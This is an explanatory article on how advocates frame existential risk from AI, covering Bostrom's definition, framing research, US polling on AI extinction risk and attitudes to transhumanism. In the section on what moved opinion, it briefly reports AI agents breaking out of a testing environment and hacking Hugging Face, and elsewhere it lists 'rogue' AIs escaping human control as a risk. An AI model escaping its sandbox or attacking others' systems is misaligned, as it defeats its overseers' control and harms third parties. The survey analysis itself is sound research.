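# How to frame public advocacy on existential risk from advanced technology

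## What is existential risk advocacy, and what does framing mean?

Existential risk advocacy is the effort to convince the public, officials and scientists that some technologies could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and that people should act to prevent this. Physicists gave warnings of this kind about nuclear weapons from 1945 onwards. The groups that use the term "existential risk" today are newer, and most of them work on artificial intelligence. They broadly agree about the danger but disagree considerably about how to present it: whether to open with extinction or a more immediate concern, how much of their wider outlook to reveal, and who should speak.

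### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect (one person, a region or the whole world) and whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Only risks that are both global and terminal count as existential. Bostrom therefore excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The definition doesn't depend on probability, so an existential risk can be very unlikely.

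Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The definition should therefore specify premature extinction, which is what Greaves identifies as catastrophic in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

The second half of Bostrom's definition matters more for advocacy, because it depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. For Bostrom, that potential included developing into "posthumanity", and one of his four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life continues but people can never do so. A reader who has no wish to become posthuman may not consider this a disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a more familiar example of a catastrophe without extinction, a permanent dystopia. In what follows, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss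 of humanity's prospects. Public campaigns mostly mention only extinction.

Advocates have changed their minds about which technology to fear most. In 2002 Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of ways to go extinct, because someone might release bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, and a genetically engineered virus fifth. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Today advocates worry most about AI, then about engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. They seldom mention nanotechnology except as a tool that a hostile AI might use.

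The third item on Bostrom's list, between nuclear war and superintelligence, was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. He knew this might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest. That is a respectable choice for a philosopher, though a campaigner who wants a hearing from a parliamentary committee would probably cut the item.

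Bostrom illustrated how AI could do such damage with a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists four causes: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. Only the last requires the listener to imagine a machine that pursues its own goals. An advocate can therefore warn that terrorists, reckless companies or runaway machines could cause the same catastrophe, and each warning will reach different people.

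### The ideas and the groups

Much of this advocacy grew from a set of ideas that few outsiders hold in combination. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. Many transhumanists of the 1990s also expected a "singularity", a point at which machines cleverer than people design still cleverer ones and the future becomes impossible to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first wanted to hasten the singularity but later came to fear it, wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking. The rationality community formed around these essays and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, took up the cause in the 2010s and provided much of its funding. Philosophers close to that movement developed longtermism, the view that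 the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, often most of all. If extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, even a small reduction in its probability looks enormously valuable.

People can think that AI might kill everyone without holding any of these ideas, and the advocates who hold them often say so. Some still state them enthusiastically. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong contributor entirely supports immortality, merging with machines and spreading across the galaxies, and objects to current AI development only on the grounds that it will kill us first. The contributor supposes that most fellow advocates feel roughly the same.

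Anyone who argued like that in a television interview would be delivering a full-worldview message, which presents the danger together with the philosophy, forecasts and values that convinced the advocates of it. With a single-concern message, advocates ask the audience to accept only one danger and one remedy. Those who prefer the single concern argue that a newcomer can take in only so many unfamiliar ideas at once, and that every odd claim makes the speaker less credible.

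Five organisations come up again and again in this debate.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began with technical research and now puts most of its effort into warning the public and policymakers.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
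- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- PauseAI organises street protests and volunteers in many countries. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.
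- ControlAI lobbies legislators. The same post credits its three-person team with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

### Framing and persuasion

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress so that the audience gives different weight to beliefs it already holds, whereas persuasion means changing what the audience believes to be true. In political science, *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) draws this distinction between its theory of framing and older theories of persuasion, and reports an experiment whose results supported the distinction.

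Two ways of talking about AI show the difference. Many people assume that programmers write a chatbot's code line by line and can see exactly what it will do. An advocate who explains that developers train these systems, and cannot fully tell how they work inside, is trying to persuade listeners by giving them a new belief. Another advocate asks, "If anyone does manage to control a superhuman machine, who will it be?" Listeners learn almost nothing from this question. If it works, it does so because they already distrust governments, corporations and billionaires. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* contains versions of both approaches.

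*Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion* (Harris, 2021) reviewed research on other causes for social movements and found that direct attempts to change attitudes tend to have small or very small effects. The LessWrong contributor also infers from the review that persuasion works least well on people who already know the subject well, while framing works better on them, so advocates should take great care over their first contact with a new audience. The contributor concludes that AI researchers, officials and heavy social-media users have made up their minds, and that the general public is the audience still to be won over. One commenter disagreed, saying that machine-learning researchers revise their views on these questions all the time.

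There is a little direct evidence on this point. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion on AI risk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more (a correlation of -0.38 between familiarity and the size of the shift). This is consistent with the idea that first contact matters most, but people who already knew the arguments may have arrived with high estimates and had less room to rise. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also not typical of the public.

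### Two kinds of framing

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, named them equivalency framing and emphasis framing.

In equivalency framing, the speaker puts the same facts in different words. The classic example is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes, described by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would), and 78% chose the gamble. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* notes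 that a change of scale, such as giving a figure per day or per year, can have a similar effect. An advocate could likewise state the same estimate of extinction risk per year or per century.

Emphasis framing means stressing one relevant aspect of an issue over another. In Druckman's example, people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker treats it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both are real considerations, not two wordings of one fact, and the frame affects which of them people have in mind when they form a view.

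Disputes among AI advocates are nearly all about emphasis, for example whether a campaign should talk about extinction or about jobs. A present-harm message covers effects already felt or close at hand, such as lost jobs, harm to children or loss of privacy, and no rewording would turn it into a message about extinction. In practice, it also changes what people believe. A worker who hears for the first time that AI might replace her learns something as well as changing her priorities. When an experiment compares two whole messages, it can therefore be hard to tell whether a new belief or a new emphasis caused the effect. The messenger, meaning the person or organization the audience hears the message from, is a further complication, because people may respond differently to the same sentence from a scientist than from an activist.

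According to Druckman, whether framing is manipulative depends on the kind of framing. A competent citizen's preferences should not depend on arbitrary wording, but many people's did in the disease problem. Emphasis is less troubling, because a person who thinks about public safety after hearing about it is responding to a real consideration. Druckman concluded from the evidence overall that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether an advocate who talks only about jobs while privately worrying about extinction is being honest with the audience.

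Wording also affects the polls that advocates often quote. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Wording can affect polls on AI development even more, because "pause", "slow" and "ban", unlike "not allow" and "forbid", mean different things.

### What a campaign may want

"Does this message work?" is an incomplete question until the campaign says what it wants from the audience. There are at least five possibilities:

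- belief in the danger;
- support for a policy, such as safety tests before release or an international pause;
- salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote, give or act, as opposed to whether they agree when asked;
- action, from signing a petition to joining a march;
- recruits to specialist work, in technical research or in policy.

One of these often occurs without the others, so they are not steps in a single sequence from belief to action. After the Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed that AI existential risk should be a global priority. That result measures only agreement, even though the word "priority" suggests salience. Respondents had just heard a talk about AI, and they could agree without giving anything up or ranking any other problem lower.

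Public concern about AI looks much weaker when surveys make people rank it against other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, think this gap matters because elites and lobbies tend to decide the issues that voters rank low. Making people more afraid does not necessarily close the gap. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about existential threats made readers more afraid of such scenarios, but they were still more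 worried about present risks.

Recruitment places different demands on framing. A research institute may need only a few hundred unusual people, so its message can baffle everyone else, while a campaign for a law needs many ordinary people. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that early warnings of mortal danger moved today's AI safety advocates to act, which probably makes those advocates poor judges of what moves other people. They have not measured this, but it is a sensible caution for anyone who picks slogans by asking colleagues.

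Climate research provides the best example of one message pushing two outcomes in opposite directions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers planted a tree for each page completed.

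The intervention that stirred up negative emotions raised willingness to share the most, by 12.1 percentage points over a control group that read a literary passage. The largest gains in belief and policy support were much smaller: 2.3 points for belief, from making climate change feel closer, and 2.6 points for policy support, from writing a letter to someone in a future generation. All three interventions appeared to reduce tree planting, the only hard task among the four measures.

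Fatigue may explain part of this. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had just written a letter may have had no patience left for screening numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions appeared to increase planting. They left it to later studies to test whether these gains would extend to behaviour that requires something other than time, such as giving money.

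## How have public views of AI risk formed?

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,819 American adults on 18–22 May 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, as The Hill reported in *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). A Reuters/Ipsos poll released the week before found that about six in ten Americans viewed AI as a threat.

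Neither poll measured concern about extinction specifically. Respondents could take "threaten humanity" to mean anything from mass unemployment to killer robots, and those who expected AI to do both harm and good had to choose one. The alarm was also rather abstract. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might replace them.

Two years later Americans were still fairly evenly divided about AI in everyday life. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 38% expected more good than harm (Barron, 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll*). Quinnipiac has since repeated this question, which makes it unusually useful for tracking opinion. Most polls on AI risk use new wording each time, so a higher number in a later poll may reflect a different question rather than a change of mind.

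### How many Americans think AI could end humanity?

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.

Those three answers add up to 63%, and Common Dreams ran the story under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Without the moderate answers, the figure falls to 37%. Leaving them out gives 43% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 34% among people who voted for Donald Trump, based on the breakdown in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

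Leaving out "moderate" answers may be too strict, because someone who sincerely believes there is a moderate chance that everyone will die agrees with the advocates on the main point. But "moderate" is also an easy answer for someone who has never considered the question, and the published percentages don't distinguish between the two groups. "Fear" was the headline writer's word. Respondents had rated the size of the risk, not their feelings about it.

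Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher figure. It surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That total combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were only somewhat concerned. The wording also makes it easy to express concern, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely.

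In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about a list of possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

The strongest answers in these polls are much closer together (37% almost certain or significant, 38% very concerned, 33% high risk) than the headline figures of 63%, 73% and 33%. Between a third and two-fifths of Americans therefore hold a strong version of the belief. Someone who saw only the headline figures might conclude that opinion was swinging wildly or that polls on the subject are worthless. An advocate can honestly quote the narrower range, which is striking even without the moderate answers.

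People still worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would grow.

The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When a Quinnipiac University poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models for harm. Many advocates, by contrast, see a machine that pursues its own goals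 as the central danger.

People in both parties are concerned about AI, but Democrats more so than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may lower the Republican figure, although no one has tested this. Neither party is widely trusted on the issue. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September, 23% trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

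### Stop, slow down or carry on?

Most Americans have favoured slower AI development since at least August 2023, when YouGov ran a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported the results in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The institute had an interest in the outcome, but pollsters without one later got similar results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports one of these polls, by Axios and Harris, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports another, by AP-NORC. Responses depend a good deal on the options a poll offers.

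| Poll | Date and sample | Choices offered | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | August 2023, 1,001 Americans | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Vox |
| Axios Harris | May 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance fast despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance fast | The Daily Beast |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue | Anadolu Agency |
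| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Four options for AI companies, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

Politico and Quinnipiac polled people less than two weeks apart. Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% wanted the pause. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown as a third option, and only 30% supported stopping. The polls used different samples and wording, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the most likely explanation is that many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continued development would prefer something milder. The CBS poll is consistent with this, since most respondents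 wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% answered either "stop" or "slow down". A campaign that quoted this figure as support for a halt would wrongly include the 47% who chose "slow down" when they could have chosen "stop".

Some of the other questions make caution too easy to choose. Few people will pick an option that involves mistakes, so the 77% in the Axios Harris poll is not surprising. Politico's version gave a reason for each side, so someone who thought AI was both dangerous and far from good enough had no answer that fitted.

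In the Politico poll, 22% of people didn't know whether they wanted a pause, according to Blaze Media, including 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. The share must have been well above 22% among everyone else, most of whom probably did not vote in 2024. Support for a pause therefore comes disproportionately from people who already follow politics.

About three-quarters of respondents chose the slower option as early as 2023, and again in 2025 and 2026. The wording changed each time, so the figures don't form a trend, but they give no sign that warnings in 2026 changed the minds of a public that had previously wanted to move fast.

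### What moved opinion?

Americans had new reasons to worry about AI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Pointer mentions further breaches at private companies, research institutions and government agencies, as well as OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

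In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also warned that AI could kill everyone. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned before his equity had vested, according to an NDTV report of September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

Public First did its fieldwork in the middle of all this, as Blaze Media points out. But the only question asked both before and after the summer gives little support for the idea that the hack and the resignations caused the result.

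In April 2025, 44% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 38% expected more good. By September 2026, the figures were 53% and 34%. Quinnipiac describes the September result as "little changed" from its poll of 30 March 2026, so nearly all the shift happened by the end of March, more than three months before the Hugging Face attack and five months before the resignations.

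This does not prove that the events had no effect. The question is about daily life, and a person who reads that AI agents attacked a company may worry more about human survival without changing her view of the chatbot she uses for recipes. Quinnipiac's 2023 question about humanity can't serve as a baseline for that worry, because a choice between "threaten" and "help" differs too much from a scale of concern about survival. The summer's incidents could also have contributed to the high figure for hacking in the ABC poll, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with. The Quinnipiac series does make it unlikely that a calm public suddenly turned against AI in the summer of 2026.

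Explaining public views of AI risk by news coverage has the same weakness. The hack, the resignations and the reports about them reached the public together, so polls cannot separate their effects. Experiments that show people one warning at a time are better suited to doing so.

In a Public First poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. The warnings may therefore have persuaded some people, but the poll doesn't show that they did. The level of belief in these leaders' sincerity is surprising given Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps people find executives more believable when they speak against their own products than when they praise them.

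Science fiction probably doesn't explain why Americans became gloomier about AI between 2025 and 2026. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brought up "Terminator", in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but he said his main concern was the possible loss of jobs, including his own. The film also dates from 1984, so it can't explain the recent change. It may help explain why so many Americans found the idea of a threat to humanity familiar as early as May 2023, when few had used a chatbot for long. But if films strongly shaped opinion, we would expect people to fear autonomous machines more than human misuse, and they don't.

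Evidence from other countries also counts against explaining public views of AI by films or headlines alone. Gallup reported in September 2026 that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western ones (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). People in most of those countries can watch the same films and read about the same American companies, so the difference must come from something else, such as what people expect AI to do to their own country's economy. People can hope for growth while fearing the worst case, so general optimism doesn't show how they judge the risk of extinction. Even so, advocates should be slow to assume that American poll numbers apply in Lagos or Jakarta.

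The effect of chatbot use on public views is harder to assess. If people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, those who knew it best should have become less afraid. In 2023 the youngest adults were an exception to the general pessimism, according to Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy. In April 2025 members of Generation Z and millennials reported to Quinnipiac that they knew more about AI than older people did. Younger people were also less cautious in the Axios Harris poll the following month, in which 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials preferred slower development, compared with 91% of baby boomers.

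By the autumn of 2026 the age pattern had reversed, with young adults more negative about AI than older ones. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, against 60% of those aged 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Familiarity with AI has not reassured young people, though these figures don't show whether heavy use made them more worried. Comparing frequent users with non-users of the same age would help to settle that.

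Economic insecurity fits the pattern better. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of young Americans named economics or affordability as their country's top problem in 2025, compared with 13% of those aged 55 and over. Expectations of AI also differ by income. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 59% of people who earned less than $50,000 expected AI to do them more harm than good, while 60% of more affluent people expected more good than harm.

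Fear for jobs was also rising. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. In an online survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and CivicScience on 1–26 October 2026, pessimists about AI's effect on jobs outnumbered optimists by 30 points. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Американцы считают, что ИИ уничтожит рабочие места* (2026) that optimists were ahead on only one of six topics, economic growth, so Americans seem to expect AI to make the country richer but the gains to go to other people.

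The CBS poll provides a more direct link, since people who feared for jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in general. For the hack, the resignations and the news coverage, the only evidence is timing. But the poll shows only a correlation. Worry about jobs may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who dislike AI for other reasons may also expect it to destroy jobs.

### Why agreement overstates commitment

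In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of respondents thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Majorities of that size usually produce laws if the people in them care enough to punish politicians who do nothing, but people can agree with a pollster without caring that much.

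In an October AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters said new laws to regulate AI should be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten chose lower living costs, seven in ten chose an end to the war with Iran, and about half chose the budget deficit.

AI was an even lower priority when people considered how to vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. By comparison, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war. The figure for the economy looks sound, since *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters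 told the Pew Research Center the economy was very important to their vote.

Advocates could reasonably find it encouraging that 35% of Americans put AI among the issues that mattered most in a year with a war and high prices. Comparing this figure with the June 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues can't show how far AI has risen, because they asked people for a ranking, while AP-NORC let people name several issues.

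Even this figure probably overstates AI's salience, because the pollster mentioned AI to respondents, as in every poll described so far. A prompt reminds people of an issue they might not have thought about for weeks, and someone who reads "human extinction" on a screen is unlikely to answer that it's unimportant. An open question tests salience better, because people must think of the problem themselves.

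Gallup has asked Americans for about 90 years what they think is the most important problem facing the country. It put a similar question to people in 107 countries between March and October 2025. An average of 23% named the economy, more than twice the share that named work, politics or security, according to *Gallup*, a report by the Greek site Newsbomb. About a third of Americans named politics and government. Neither AP nor Newsbomb mentions AI in its account of the answers, so the share who named it was probably small. However, Gallup finished its interviews before the events of 2026, and some people who would now name AI may not have thought of it then.

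People also see AI as a bigger problem for society than for themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. While 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, only 27% of workers told Gallup they worried about technology making their own job obsolete. When people expect a danger to affect mainly others, they can easily deplore it and still put off dealing with it.

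The answers may not be very firm. Most people have had little reason to decide how likely human extinction is, so many of them presumably come up with an answer on the spot, based on whatever they last heard or on the wording of the question. The 18-point gap between Politico's "pause" and Quinnipiac's "stop" fits this explanation. To measure how firm the answers are, a pollster would have to ask the same people again some weeks later and count how many changed their answers.

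### Did AI affect votes in November 2026?

AI was an issue in the 2026 US elections to some extent, mostly through data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their systems. In a CBS News exit poll of thousands of voters, data centres were a major factor for over half. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns.

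Voters can call any number of issues "a major factor", so the label doesn't show that an issue was a top priority. When the exit poll asked voters to pick a single top issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). Gallup had used a stricter measure in its earlier survey of 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October, in which only 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in that survey. Climate change came last of the 11 topics at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Data centres therefore mattered about as much to voters as climate change, an issue campaigners have worked on for decades.

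People can oppose a data centre without fearing that AI will cause extinction. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose one nearby, but in earlier CBS polling, people who were sceptical of a local data centre were thinking mainly of the environment and the strain on resources. A resident who objects to the noise and the water bill might not mind the same company training the same model in another state.

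The issue didn't weaken many party loyalties either, as far as the exit poll can show. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and CBS News concludes that the issue benefited Democratic candidates. Yet most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

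## What does the public think of transhumanist ideas?

Some advocates worry that people who find transhumanist hopes such as immortality ridiculous will also dismiss their warnings about AI. Surveys can test part of this worry. Americans firmly reject some transhumanist technologies, especially brain implants, but are much warmer towards several of the aims behind them.

### Which enhancements do people want?

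The fullest evidence comes from two large American surveys by Pew Research Center. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) covers 4,726 adults surveyed in March 2016. *AI and Human Enhancement* (March 2022) draws on a survey of 10,260 adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*.

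Some survey questions in 2021 described a goal but not how to achieve it. When asked about slowing the ageing process so that the average person lives decades longer, 41% of respondents were excited, 29% were concerned, and the rest were equally excited and concerned. 47% were excited by techniques that would let some people "far more quickly and accurately process information".

Pew Research Center then asked about pursuing that last goal with a computer chip surgically implanted in the brain. Only 13% thought widespread use of such chips would be a good idea for society, while 56% thought it would be a bad idea and 31% weren't sure. 78% said they would not want one themselves.

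Being excited by a possibility differs from thinking it good for society, so the drop from 47% to 13% exaggerates how much the chip itself put people off. But other answers suggest that much of the objection is to the device. About half of respondents expected hackers to access people's information "a lot", and 59% would find the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects off.

The same technologies are popular as medicine, as these answers from the 2021 survey show.

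| Technology | To treat illness or disability | To enhance healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | 77% favour helping paralysed people move; 64% favour treating mental decline in old age | 25% favour and 42% oppose searching the internet by thought alone |
| Gene editing | 71% favour treating a disease the person already has | 74% oppose making a baby more attractive |
| Robotic exoskeleton | 79% favour helping people with physical limitations | 49% oppose extra strength for recreation |

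Editing an embryo to reduce a healthy baby's risk of disease falls between medicine and enhancement, and opinion on it is split. TechNewsLit (2022) reports that 30% called it a good idea for society and 30% called it a bad one. In 2016, 48% said they would want it for their own baby and 50% said they would not.

Support for enhancement also falls as the change gets bigger. In 2016 Pew Research Center asked people about a synthetic blood that would make them faster and stronger. Of those surveyed, 47% considered it an appropriate use of technology if it brought people up to their own peak, but only 28% did if it took them far above any human known to date. This is a problem for transhumanists, who aim to go beyond the human range.

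Views on lifespan seem similar. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, on the site Lifespan.io, describes a survey in which 23% of men and 15% of women preferred the most radical scenario, while 41% of men and 44% of women preferred a longer life without immortality. About a quarter of each sex preferred no change. Lifespan.io campaigns for life extension, so these figures warrant more caution than Pew's.

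Between the two Pew surveys, the share of Americans who would refuse a brain chip rose from 66% to 78%. The descriptions of the chip were similar but not identical, so the wording may explain some of the rise. Even so, Americans do not appear to have become more willing to get a brain implant, despite five years of publicity.

### Has opinion changed since?

The best recent evidence comes from Switzerland. *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) compares a survey of 1,000 people in 2023 with one of 1,078 different people in 2025. Both surveys were about devices that people wear or have implanted for non-medical reasons. Respondents rated their agreement with transhumanist statements from 1 to 5, and the average rating for every statement was below the midpoint.

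Agreement also fell, from 2.27 to 1.99 for the statement "These technologies can solve almost all societal problems" and from 2.83 to 2.71 for a statement that they can enhance physical and mental abilities in a targeted way. Reported use rose from 5.1% to 8.9% over the same two years, though some respondents wrongly counted pacemakers. Frascaria and colleagues conclude that people are now taking up such devices for practical reasons rather than out of belief.

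That seems plausible, but the statements are a rough test of transhumanism. A person can want to live to 300 and still think it absurd that implants will solve almost all of society's problems. One answer also moved sharply in the opposite direction: the average rating of how far the devices could help bring about a higher, "posthuman" form of life rose from 1.51 in 2023 to 2.16 in 2025. This was the biggest change on any item about beliefs, benefits or risks, though the 2025 rating is still low.

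*Public opinion on being human in 2035 topline* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) describes a survey of 1,005 US adults on 17–20 July 2025. *Public views on being human in 2035* (Rainy, 2025) reports that 52% expected AI to change human capacities deeply or even revolutionise them by 2035, and that Americans expected the changes to be mostly negative. Respondents were judging the effects of using AI, not of implants. Still, about half the public already accepts the transhumanist forecast that technology will soon change what people are like.

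None of these surveys asked about merging with machines in those words. Pew's question about searching the internet by thought comes closest, and 31% of respondents had no settled view on it.

### Who objects most?

Opinions on human enhancement differ widely by religion. Pew Research Center asked Americans whether brain chips were "meddling with nature" and crossed a line, or were no different from other ways humans try to better themselves. Among highly religious Americans, 81% chose "meddling", as did 79% of white evangelical Protestants. Most atheists (61%) and agnostics (55%) said brain chips were no different.

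But even among Americans with low religious commitment, more people thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society (44%) than good (20%). So an advocate would be mostly wrong to blame the public's lack of enthusiasm on religion.

Women are more wary than men. Only 6% of women called brain chips a good idea for society, compared with 20% of men. Men were also more likely than women to belong to the most enthusiastic group in the Swiss surveys, although the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

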